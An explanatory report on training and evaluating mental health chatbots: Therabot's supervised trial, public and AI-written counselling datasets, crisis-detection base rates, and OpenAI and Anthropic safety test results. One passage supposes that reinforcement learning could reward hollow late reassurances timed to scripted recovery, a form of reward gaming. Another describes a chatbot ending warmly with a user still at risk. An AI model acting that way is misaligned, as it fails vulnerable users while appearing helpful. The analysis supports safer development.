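Staff also read every message, and during the first half of the trial Jacobson did so himself, usually within an hour. The Star's article says a person checked Therabot's replies before users saw them, but Jacobson and The Mental Elf describe checks afterwards, so a bad reply could reach someone before staff noticed it. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000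 in all, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. This rate is encouraging, but staff were supervising the chatbot constantly.

### What the trial can't say about the data

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot fine-tuned on expert-written dialogues and monitored by staff can help people more than a waiting list does. It can't show whether the dialogues made the difference, because everyone who used Therabot used a version trained on them. To test that, researchers would have to give some participants the same underlying model with different training data, or with only written instructions, and supervise all the groups equally.

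Comparing Therabot with ChatGPT would not be enough to isolate the effect of training data, because products can also differ in their underlying models, instructions and interfaces. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone, which is a useful test of the two products but has the same limitation. Jacobson warned in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that Therabot's results do not apply to other AI products.

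Expert-written dialogues teach a model how to act in the situations their writers think of, but in other situations the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. In one case that the researchers corrected during the trial, a number of users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection in detail and asked Therabot how to treat it. Therabot gave them advice, but the researchers would have wanted it to send them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice fairly reasonable, but the team had not anticipated the situation and contacted everyone concerned. Therabot's medical knowledge very probably came from pretraining, since manuals for cognitive behavioural therapy don't explain how to treat infections.

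### Smaller collections that anyone can use

Most teams can't write a dataset on this scale, and many use public ones instead. Four well-known examples come from very different kinds of conversation.

| Dataset | Size | Who speaks | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) | 1,053 conversations of about 30 messages each | Crowdworkers: one describes a problem, and one with brief training offers support | Clinical treatment and crisis support |
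| AnnoMI (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2022) | 133 transcribed videos | Therapists and clients in demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a way to help people find their own reasons to change | Text chat and most other kinds of therapy |
| CounselChat (Bertagnolli, 2020) | About 2,800 answers | Therapists answering questions on a public website | Any exchange after the first answer |
| MentalChat16K (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) | 16,113 pairs of questions and answers | Health coaches and family caregivers in 6,338 pairs; a language model wrote the other 9,775 | Whole conversations, and real people with a wide range of problems |

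ESConv comes closest to an ordinary supportive chat. It records how distressed people felt before and after each conversation, though this shows only whether they felt better minutes later. Its supporters could choose from several strategies, including self-disclosure, in which they mention a similar experience of their own. A person can do this honestly and kindly, but a chatbot that copies it will invent the experience, which is a milder version of the problem with the forum data.

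AnnoMI's transcripts are of speech, so they have the same weakness as the videos that Therabot's makers used. Of the 133 transcripts, 23 demonstrate bad practice. These are valuable for teaching a program to tell good counselling from bad, but a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on the whole set without checking the labels will train it to imitate both.

In CounselChat, a therapist gets one message from a stranger and writes one answer, often with a good deal of advice, but can't ask a question and wait for the reply. A model trained on these answers may learn to give advice before the problem is clear. It may never learn to ask directly about suicide when someone hints at it, then respond to what the person says next.

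MentalChat16K looks much larger than the others, but 61% of it is synthetic. The rest comes from 378 interviews with people caring for someone in palliative or hospice care. A language model rewrote these interviews as separate questions and answers, which protects privacy but removes the speakers' own words and the order of the conversation.

Combining the four collections would fill some of these gaps but not the most dangerous one, because none of them was built to show skilled help for someone in immediate danger. The ESConv paper explicitly makes no claim that systems trained on its dataset could treat people at risk of self-harm.

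### Is expert writing still worth the cost?

More than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot, including testing and other development. The Star reports that drafting the scenarios and responses alone took three years. The team can't simply replace this work with conversations from its trials. Heinz told Valley News that it has never trained Therabot on them, because that would require every participant's consent and reliable anonymisation.

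Developers can reuse a dataset written for one model with a newer one. Jacobson told Hepburn that his team does this, which makes the new version behave much like the old one.

Newer models may also need less of this data. In 2019 developers had to teach a model how to hold a supportive conversation, while today's general-purpose models can do this before any special training. *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024) used three small models to keep the treatment cheap, but expected the task to be considerably easier with larger ones.

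*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes another approach, in which the company Limbic adds its own clinical reasoning system to an existing general-purpose model. In its study, 227 people had a session with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3 alone, with one of these models plus Limbic's system, or with a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic reports that AI reached and exceeded the highest levels of therapeutic performance. If independent researchers find the same, it will be harder to justify spending years writing scripts just to teach models technique. But the company was testing its own product, and good ratings for ordinary sessions are weak evidence of how the system would handle rare emergencies.

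Therabot's makers still see a strong case for purpose-built systems. Heinz told Valley News in August 2026 that there is "a big difference" between using Therabot and using ChatGPT for mental health symptoms. He may be right, but Therabot's published trial can't support the comparison, because no participants were assigned to ChatGPT and it tested a version of Therabot built on models far weaker than today's.

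A strong model probably needs fewer expert examples of how to sound warm or explain a breathing exercise, but it may need just as many of when to stop, because a more capable model would have given the users with infections even more convincing medical advice. If so, clinicians' time would be better used on unusual and dangerous situations than on thousands of routine sessions.

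## Can conversations written by AI fill the gap?

Writing dialogues by hand is slow, so many developers have a language model write them. A model can produce thousands of these synthetic dialogues in a few days, and no client has to agree to a recording. A single exchange often looks like real counselling, but it is harder to make a whole conversation unfold as a real one would and to cover the unusual situations that developers tend to miss.

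### Four ways to write a conversation

One method starts with text written by real people. *SMILE* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2023) took questions and answers from a Chinese mental health forum and used ChatGPT to rewrite each pair as a conversation of at least ten exchanges, producing 55,165 dialogues. Each pair already contains the client's problem and the advice, so the model only has to invent the back-and-forth.

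The forum posts also make the dialogues more varied. The researchers generated 500 dialogues from a single fixed instruction, 500 from the same kind of instruction plus a topic from a list of 60, and 500 from forum posts. The dialogues from the fixed instruction contained 4,174 different words and word fragments, those with an added topic 6,032, and those from forum posts 10,447. The original posts and answers were shorter but contained 11,785.

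In a second method, one model writes both sides of the conversation. The best-known example is CACTUS, an English collection of 31,577 dialogues. According to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 turned a persona with a negative thought into an intake form, chose three CBT techniques and drafted a plan that led to a healthier version of the thought. GPT-4o then wrote the whole session in one go. Because the plan sets the ending in advance, the model can give the client exactly the doubts that the counsellor's next technique resolves.

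In a third method, two models take turns, one as the client and one as the counsellor, and neither knows what the other will write next. This sounds more realistic, but when Gong and colleagues tried it, the models often missed natural stopping points and kept talking until the software cut them off, and the client sometimes began to counsel the counsellor. CACTUS used one model to write both sides because human raters found those dialogues more natural.

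The fourth method plans the session before writing it. Qi and Inaba (2026) developed it in *CounselTraj* after comparing synthetic clients with human ones. The human clients came from KokoroChat, a set of 6,589 sessions in which trained Japanese counsellors played both roles. They began with short messages, opened up in the middle and wrote less again towards the end. Synthetic clients generally wrote most at the start. They gave fewer short answers, disclosed more, and more often asked for advice or expressed positive feelings. Training on them therefore gives a chatbot few examples of clients who answer briefly several times before saying what is wrong.

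Synthetic sessions were also short. The SMILE dialogues averaged fewer than six exchanges, despite the instruction to write ten, while KokoroChat sessions averaged about 35.

To plan better sessions, Qi and Inaba had a language model label each message in 1,006 highly rated KokoroChat sessions by its function, such as open question, reflection, hesitation or resistance. They then shortened each session and trained a small model to predict the full session's sequence of labels from the short version. This model plans a full session from a short synthetic dialogue, and another model writes messages that roughly follow the plan.

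The researchers tested CounselTraj, which uses a plan to lengthen counselling dialogues, on 600 short dialogues from three collections. Two language models scored the dialogues from 0 to 5 for completeness, counselling quality and client engagement. The originals averaged 2.36. Asking a model to lengthen them without a plan raised the average to only 2.43, while CounselTraj raised it to 4.24. Using a plan made for an unrelated dialogue still raised it to 3.41, so more than half of the improvement came from having any plan at all.

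Three psychology students preferred the CounselTraj versions to the originals in 71–76% of comparisons. Compared with counselling dialogues from professional books, CounselTraj won 28% of the time, tied 26% and lost 46%. Planning therefore improves AI-written sessions, but they are still not as good as human-written ones.

### A plausible ending by a different route

Process fidelity is how closely a synthetic dialogue matches the way real support unfolds turn by turn. It matters because a dialogue can end plausibly even if the client's recovery makes no sense. In November 2026, Gong and colleagues published a comparison of ten datasets on this measure, using ESConv, an open collection of chats between crowdworkers, as the reference. Two other datasets fell between real and synthetic: AnnoMI, in which people acted out the sessions, and PsyDial, which keeps real counsellors' messages but has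 a model write the clients'. Four were published synthetic collections, including CACTUS. The researchers generated the other three, 2,050 dialogues in all, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone or in pairs.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each message one of 38 emotion labels, which the researchers converted into a distress score from 0 to 1. On a sample of 705 client messages, its labels matched those of Claude Opus 4.8 in 70% of cases and those of Gemini 3.6 Flash in 67%. No human took part in that check, so mistakes shared by all three models could have gone unnoticed.

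In ESConv, 95.2% of conversations began with the client in a negative mood and 67.3% ended in a positive one. Clients first reached low distress (0.33 or less) 56% of the way through on average, and after that they were in low distress in 53.4% of messages. About half of the fall in distress came in the last fifth of the conversation.

The synthetic collections differed from this pattern in different ways. In SimPsyDial, which two GPT-4 models wrote from real forum posts, 84.2% of conversations ended positively. In the researchers' main set of two-model dialogues, only 19.5% did, and in 43.7% the client's mood never changed between negative, neutral and positive. Some of these differences come directly from the instructions. CACTUS clients often went straight from self-doubt to hope, as expected from a script that leads to a chosen thought. The instructions for PsychEval, another synthetic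 collection, called for resistance and uneven emotions, and its clients changed mood more often than real ones.

The researchers also sorted the conversations into five typical routes, from early recovery to distress that stays high. The most common route accounted for 30% of ESConv conversations and the least common for 12%. In one early set of dialogues between two models, 93% followed the same route, with high distress throughout. Generating ten times as many dialogues in the same way would mostly add more that follow this route, even if every client had a different name and problem.

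### Does the client react to the counsellor?

The researchers measured responsiveness by how much the counsellor's latest message helps to predict the client's next level of distress (low, medium or high), given the present level. This is the conditional mutual information I(X; Y′ | Y), where X is what the counsellor did, Y is the client's distress before it and Y′ is the distress after it.

For example, suppose that half of very distressed clients are calmer in their next message. Predicting which ones is like predicting a coin toss, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose also that counsellors ask a question half the time and make a suggestion the other half, and that clients are calmer after 62% of suggestions but 38% of questions. Knowing what the counsellor did lowers the uncertainty to about 0.96 bits, so it provides about 0.04 bits of information. If clients were calmer after 50% of both,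 knowing what the counsellor did would provide no information. The full measure averages the results for low, medium and high distress, weighted by how often each occurs.

If counsellors save their suggestions for the end of a conversation and clients always cheer up at the end, suggestions will predict relief even though neither person is reacting to the other. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the counsellors' labels among moments with the same level of client distress and in the same fifth of the conversation. They then recalculated the measure on the shuffled data and subtracted the result from the original figure.

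The table gives the corrected figures for the strategy of the counsellor's message, such as a question or a suggestion, and for its emotional tone.

| Dataset | Writer | Ending positive | Information from strategy (bits) | Information from tone (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Two people | 67.3% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| CACTUS | One model with a plan | 78.2% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| SimPsyDial | Two models | 84.2% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
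| PsyChain | A chain of cooperating models | 88.2% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| New dialogues, main one-model set | One model | 60.8% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| New dialogues, main two-model set | Two models | 19.5% | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The counsellor's tone was less informative about the client's next state in every synthetic collection than in ESConv. Strategy was also less informative in most collections. In the example, the result for the main two-model set would correspond to clients being calmer after 53.5% of suggestions and 46.5% of questions. CACTUS matched ESConv on strategy, but Gong and colleagues attribute this to its single author following a plan in which the client improves after a suggestion.

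The link is weak even in ESConv, since the maximum with three levels of distress would be about 1.58 bits. AnnoMI, which people performed, scored only 0.012 for strategy, below SimPsyDial, so a low score doesn't prove that a machine wrote the dialogue. ESConv is also an imperfect model of good practice because its supporters talked about themselves in 11.9% of their messages, which professional counsellors generally avoid. Real crisis counselling would be a better benchmark, but researchers lack that data.

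### What better instructions changed

The mismatch might have arisen because the models' instructions didn't describe what real support looks like. To test this, Gong and colleagues wrote a new instruction for each problem and had GPT-4o generate 100 dialogues with it and 100 without. One instruction was that clients should not recover just because the conversation was nearing its end. Another was that the client's feelings should depend on the counsellor's latest message.

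The instructions improved the overall shape of the conversations. The first low-distress message came 38% of the way through instead of 26%, closer to ESConv's 56%, and positive endings rose from 53% to 58%. The mix of routes also became more like ESConv's. With samples of only 100, some of these shifts could partly be chance.

Responsiveness improved much less. The information from strategy rose from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, a third of ESConv's level, and the information from tone rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits, about a tenth of ESConv's level. Average relief after each counsellor message didn't change. The researchers also told the model to vary the counsellor's strategies, but the two most common strategies still made up 78.5% of messages, compared with 34.6% in ESConv.

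The researchers repeated the experiment with three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found the same difficulty. In each model, the instructions closed less than 15% of the gap in responsiveness and less than 15% of the gap in relief after each message. A model can follow an instruction about when a client should feel better, but it seems much worse at writing a client whose feelings depend on what the counsellor has just written.

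### What a chatbot could learn from this

Gong and colleagues argue that a chatbot trained on AI-written dialogues may learn when clients usually recover without learning which replies helped them. Suppose one counsellor asks a man who has lost his job what his mornings are like now, and another tells a similar man that he is strong. If the AI writing the dialogues makes every client's mood improve around message 30, regardless of what the counsellor said, both men will improve at that point.

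A chatbot fine-tuned on these dialogues learns to imitate both replies and to end hopefully around message 30. It sees few examples of a counsellor who misjudges a client, notices him pulling back and tries something else, because poor replies have no consequences in these dialogues. The chatbot might then say a warm goodbye to a real user who is still in danger at message 30.

Reinforcement learning could make this worse if the developer rewards replies that come just before an improvement. Suppose distress stays level in the first half of every dialogue and falls by 0.02 after each reply in the second half. A late "You've got this" would get the same reward as any other late reply, and an early question about suicide would get none. Real conversations would only partly solve this problem. In ESConv, distress fell after 48% of suggestions and 30% of questions, but a question can be the right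 reply even when it brings no immediate relief.

The study analysed dialogues and did not train chatbots on them, so it can't show how much damage the mismatch does. Qi and Inaba trained a chatbot on 10,964 of their planned dialogues and compared it with nine other Chinese counselling models. In full sessions with a client played by a language model, it scored 4.70 out of 5 and the runner-up 3.82. When the models wrote the next reply in counselling dialogues from professional books, the scores were 3.34 and 3.24. The two tests used different criteria, but the smaller lead when the client's words came from a book rather than a language model fits the worry about process fidelity.

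### Situations nobody requested

Even if AI-written conversations unfold realistically, a collection of them may leave out edge cases, because a generator tends to write what its instructions and training make likely. Suppose a model asked for realistic conversations about mental health problems would write one in a million about a man who quietly arranges care for his dog and returns borrowed tools before a suicide attempt. A collection as large as SMILE's would have only about a 5% chance of including it. A developer could get a hundred versions within an hour by describing that situation in the instructions, but only after thinking of it. Therabot's developers would have had no reason to request dialogues about sexually transmitted infections, because they hadn't expected the subject to come up.

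Developers can partly work around the problem in two ways. They can use real forum posts, which include situations no developer imagined, though only ones people are willing to post about. They can also ask a model to list rare situations, and it may well suggest some the team had missed. But developers can't tell from the list what it leaves out, so they still need something outside the model to compare it with.

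Work on detecting suicide risk shows how such a comparison can help. In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) drew 23 risk factors from a review of 51 psychology papers and looked for them in three collections of Reddit posts. Depression and anxiety dominated, while immigration, dementia, bereavement and the stigma that sexual minorities face did not appear. The researchers then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write posts on the missing subjects. Two experts checked whether each post was correctly labelled as suicidal or not, and changed about 10% of the labels.

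They then trained a small classifier to spot suicidal posts and tested it on real ones. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are suicidal) and recall (the share of suicidal posts it flags). The classifier scored 0.87 when trained on real posts, 0.81 on synthetic posts alone, and 0.91 on synthetic posts plus 30% of the real ones. Synthetic data therefore worked best as a supplement to real posts, and it greatly reduced how many of them the researchers needed.

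The gain is uncertain. The real test set had only about 98 posts, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 87% to 88%, or about one more post labelled correctly. The researchers counted no posts about immigration, dementia or bereavement in the collection that supplied the test set, so the test couldn't show whether the classifier had become better at recognising these topics. F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.90 on a synthetic test set, but language models wrote those posts too.

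A follow-up paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026), examined the inner workings of the trained classifiers. The one trained with synthetic posts more clearly distinguished subjects such as immigration and financial crisis from unrelated text. This suggests that it had learned something about those subjects, but not that it would recognise a suicidal immigrant from what that person actually writes.

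Researchers can also ask AI for cases that are difficult rather than rare. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes *DeepSuiMind*, a dataset of posts that only imply suicidal thoughts. Its makers combined automatic generation with human annotation and based the posts on psychological theories of how such thoughts show themselves, so they again had to know what to ask for.

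When developers ask a model to write conversations for a particular group of people, the output reflects what the model has learned about that group. *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (2024) compares GPT-3's accounts of what triggers depression in people of different races and genders with human accounts, and warns that a model trained on biased synthetic data can misrepresent minorities. If few members of a group post online, developers also have few real examples to check the synthetic ones against.

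### Help during a panic attack

The case for synthetic dialogue is strongest where real recordings are almost impossible to get, as during a panic attack. In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) collected posts in which people described past attacks, then used a language model to extract the setting, the trigger and how symptoms, fear and thoughts reinforced one another. They expanded the resulting 1,226 profiles to 9,997 by inventing new settings and triggers.

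GPT-4o mini then wrote a conversation for each profile in three stages from Psychological First Aid, a method for helping people immediately after a frightening event. The counsellor first finds out what is happening and guides the person somewhere safe, then steadies them with breathing and other exercises, and finally encourages them to see a human counsellor. After filtering, 8,263 dialogues remained. Three mental health professionals rated 100 of them, and their average scores on five criteria ranged from 3.75 to 4.17 out of 5.

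The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on the dialogues. They considered the scripts too tidy for real life, so they trained it further in conversations with a simulated client, which rated its replies. Three people with counselling backgrounds preferred the finished model in 66% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 30%. Three people who had lived with panic or anxiety disorders were almost evenly split, at 41.7% and 42.3%. The small model competed with GPT-4o, which suggests that synthetic data can teach a well-defined procedure, at least by the standards of the models available in 2025.

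It is less clear whether the model would calm anyone. The simulated client first showed relief after about seven turns, compared with nearly 11 when GPT-4o gave the replies, but GPT-4o also played the client. Given what Gong and colleagues found about synthetic clients, some of that relief may have had little to do with the replies. *PanicToCalm* reports no test with people during an actual attack. Every client in the dataset is having a panic attack, so training gave the model no examples of someone who describes the same racing heart and shortness of breath but is having a heart attack.

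### What can leak from the original data

Synthetic dialogues aren't necessarily anonymous. If a midwife with twins posts about her brother's death, a model that turns her post into a conversation will probably keep all three facts. *PanicToCalm* used software to remove names, addresses and similar details, and human reviewers then excluded profiles with clues to someone's identity, such as unusual anecdotes, jobs or places. This protects people better than deleting names alone, but it also removes some of the unusual situations that a developer most needs.

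Details can also leak from a chatbot after training, because language models memorise some of their training data. Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, generated about 5,700 counselling sessions from the situations of people who had sought help online. They trained their chatbot across separate computers. Each computer kept its share of the conversations and sent out only changes to the model, with random noise added. This made it harder for an attacker to tell whether a particular conversation had been in the training data. But this kind of training can't protect someone whose story appears in a published synthetic dataset.

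A third risk comes from the source material sent to the model. CACTUS and SMILE used OpenAI's models, so their makers had to send this material to an outside company. That matters little for an invented persona, but a clinic may have no right to do the same with its patients' records. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) wanted to use questionnaires and background information from 2,090 anonymised people, some with major depression, but the terms of access barred them from sending the data to services such as OpenAI's.

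They ran seven openly available models on their own computers instead, with one copy playing the client and another the therapist. Each model took about four and a half days on four graphics processors to write 2,090 conversations, which many universities and hospitals can afford. Therapists preferred chatbots fine-tuned on these conversations to other specialised mental health models, though ordinary models without this training did better on multiple-choice tests.

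If researchers run the generator on their own computers, they can base synthetic clients on symptoms from real records without showing those records to another company. The generator can still copy an unusual combination of age, job and family history into a dialogue, so someone with access to the original records has to check that the conversations don't make anyone recognisable before researchers publish them.

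## Why are dangerous conversations hard to find among ordinary ones?

Companies with popular chatbots have records of many conversations with people in crisis, but these are a tiny share of production traffic (the conversations real users have with a released chatbot). Their rarity makes them hard to find and count, and makes ordinary tests a poor guide to how well a chatbot handles them.

### How rare they are

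OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the best-known estimates. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, since one person can belong to more than one.

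OpenAI (2025) put its weekly users that month at more than 800 million, so the shares correspond to at least 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the numbers would have risen to 1.8 million and 840,000. These estimates are rough, because OpenAI may count the same person twice, for example someone who has two accounts or clears their browser's cookies. OpenAI also warns that the shares may change materially as its methods improve.

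Signs of a crisis are rarer among messages than among users, because someone in a crisis also sends messages about ordinary things. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.01%, someone who read 1,000 random messages would have about a 90% chance of finding none with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

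### What a detector finds

Developers therefore need software to pick out the messages that matter. Suppose a detector scans a million messages, of which 100 show signs of psychosis or mania, as in OpenAI's estimate. Its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 99%. It also flags 1% of ordinary messages by mistake. It then produces

100 × 0.99 = 99 real alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones.

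Of 10,098 flagged messages, fewer than one in 100 is real. This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of messages that are real cases, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is this small, improving recall barely changes precision. Perfect recall would find just one more case in the example. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one ordinary message in 100 to about one in 10,000.

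Most detectors give each message a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A higher threshold might leave 70 real alarms and 100 false ones. Precision would rise to 41%, but the detector would miss 30 cases instead of one. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases to be useful.

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a small model to flag possible suicidal thoughts, and even fiction about suicide, and then shows a banner with sources of human help. A novelist can ignore an unnecessary banner, but a false alarm matters more if the company contacts someone's family. If staff had to check all 10,098 alarms, at a minute per message, it would take them 168 hours.

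A developer can cut this work by running a slower, more accurate model on the flagged messages. If that model kept 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about 94 real cases and 500 false alarms would remain, so nearly one in six flagged messages would be real. The gain would be smaller if both models made the same mistakes, such as mistaking song lyrics or dark jokes for real cases.

In some dangerous conversations, no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation, as with the man who asks for care instructions for his dog and a note to go with some borrowed tools. Flagging every user who triggers at least one alarm would not solve this. With a 1% false alarm rate per message, someone who sends 50 ordinary messages in a week has about a 39% chance of being flagged. A detector has to interpret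 the messages together, which makes it harder to build and test.

### Why the counts are uncertain

False alarms also distort estimates of how common these conversations are. The detector in the example flags about 1% of messages, roughly 100 times the true share. A developer could subtract the false alarms, but would have to know their rate almost exactly. Suppose the developer believes the rate is 1% when it is really 0.99%. Out of a million messages, the detector flags 9,998. The developer expects about 10,000 false alarms, and so estimates that there are no real cases.

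Recall is harder to check than precision because people can measure precision by reading a sample of the flagged messages, but to measure recall they have to find the cases the detector missed. If the detector really caught only half of the 100 cases, the other 50 would be scattered among nearly 990,000 unflagged messages. Someone who read 1,000 of those messages would have only a 5% chance of seeing at least one missed case.

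Developers can instead measure recall on a collection in which people have already labelled the real cases, but this only shows how well the detector finds the kinds of case somebody thought to include. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% may therefore be too low if many people hint at their plans in ways its software misses, or too high if false alarms remain in the count.

### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

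Rarity also limits what a developer can learn from testing a chatbot's replies. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 test conversations about suicide without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. For a rate of 0.3%, that is

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05.

A chatbot that fails in three of every 1,000 conversations would still pass a test of 1,000 conversations about one time in 20. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n conversations without a failure is therefore about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which is also used in clinical trials, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

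At a failure rate of 0.3%, the chatbot would fail 3,600 people a week if each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's October 2025 estimate had one such conversation a week. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

Even this limit holds only under conditions that chatbot tests rarely meet, such as being independent of one another. If a developer makes 1,000 tests by rewording 50 scenarios, they may provide little more information than 50 separate tests, for which the upper limit is 6%.

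The tests must also be a random sample of the conversations people have. Suppose 2% of real conversations about suicide are of a kind that nobody thought to test, and the chatbot fails half of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1%, however many tests it passes. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly sampling production traffic, but if one message in 2,000 is relevant, finding 1,000 relevant messages would mean searching about two million. Searching with a detector is quicker but leaves out the cases the detector misses.

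The person or program grading the replies must also notice every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles. The result also applies only to the version the developer tested, and companies update their chatbots often.

### Why developers write hard tests

Because of these limits, developers also write tests they expect their chatbots to fail. OpenAI chooses examples especially likely to draw a bad reply and runs them before release, a form of offline evaluation. Such tests make progress much easier to measure. Suppose an update halves a chatbot's failure rate. In 1,000 typical conversations, failures might drop from two to one, which could easily be luck, but in 1,000 hard ones they might drop from 400 to 200, which is almost certainly a real improvement.

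The table shows the difference in Anthropic's results for three Claude models from 2025. It gives the share of appropriate replies in tests about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions Claude normally receives on Claude.ai.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations with several exchanges | 56% | 78% | 86% |
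| Real conversations already going wrong | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally safe on single messages, but on the hardest test, Opus 4.5 did two and a half times as well as Opus 4.1. For that test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared as feedback and had each model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Those replies came from older Claude models and were sometimes poor.

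Anthropic says the test on which Opus 4.1 scored 36% measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning. The score therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.1 failed two-thirds of the people who told it about suicidal thoughts. A failure rate in use would also depend on how often conversations reach that point. If a chatbot failed in 9% of hard conversations and 0.1% of the rest, and 2% of all conversations were hard, its overall failure rate would be about 0.28%.

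### OpenAI's results before and after its update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians. It compared the new version with the 15 August version on three sets of difficult conversations, each containing more than 1,000. A program graded the replies against OpenAI's description of good behaviour. OpenAI also estimated how much less often the new version's replies fell short of that description in actual use.

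| Subject | Acceptable replies on hard set, August | Acceptable replies on hard set, October | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o by reviewing more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and similar problems, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The clinicians did not always agree on which replies were undesirable. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

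All these measures point to a real improvement, but the jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test sets around cases its existing models were getting wrong. Suppose two equally good models each fail 1,000 of the same 10,000 conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%.

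The production figures fit this explanation. On the hard set for psychosis, mania and delusions, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with 65% in production traffic. For suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI already tested for before the update, the reductions were much closer, at 61% on the hard set and 65% in production traffic.

Scores also depend on the choice of hard cases. The August model scored 87.4% and 80.5% on two other self-harm sets in the addendum, and the October model scored 93.3% and 89.0%. The August model's self-harm scores therefore ranged from 77% to 87%, depending on the set.

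The production figures are closer to what users experience, but they show only relative changes. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could mean that unsatisfactory replies went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The figures also cover only the conversations that OpenAI detected. ChatGPT now runs on newer models, so none of these numbers describes its current behaviour.

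### How well models recognise a crisis

Independent researchers can't search ChatGPT's traffic, so they test detection on public text. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals had labelled for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' labels exactly on 82.2% of posts, GPT-5 on 81.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 78.2%. The best downloadable model tested, gpt-oss-120b, scored 76.5%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 50.2%. A majority vote of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini did best, at 84.5%.

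Some mistakes were about severity. GPT-5 labelled one teenager's uncertain thoughts of dying as active suicidal intent, although the post mentioned no plan. Others were false alarms. One person who had become anxious about taking pills mentioned having once been afraid of harming themselves. GPT-5 and Claude both labelled the post as past self-harm, but the experts saw no crisis. For ongoing child abuse, GPT-5 missed 22% of the cases (78% recall), and 46% of its alarms were false (54% precision).

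The scores for GPT and Claude may be too high. A psychologist rechecked 131 posts whose original labels differed from these models' answers, and could change the labels. Because the answers already disagreed with the labels, any changes could raise the models' scores but not lower them.

Further training involved a trade-off between precision and recall. When Byun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on about 4,200 posts labelled by the three leading models, its exact matches rose from 70% to 76%, but its average recall across the categories fell by 3.5 percentage points. They suggest that the model applied labels less readily after fine-tuning and that the training data contained too few examples of the rare categories.

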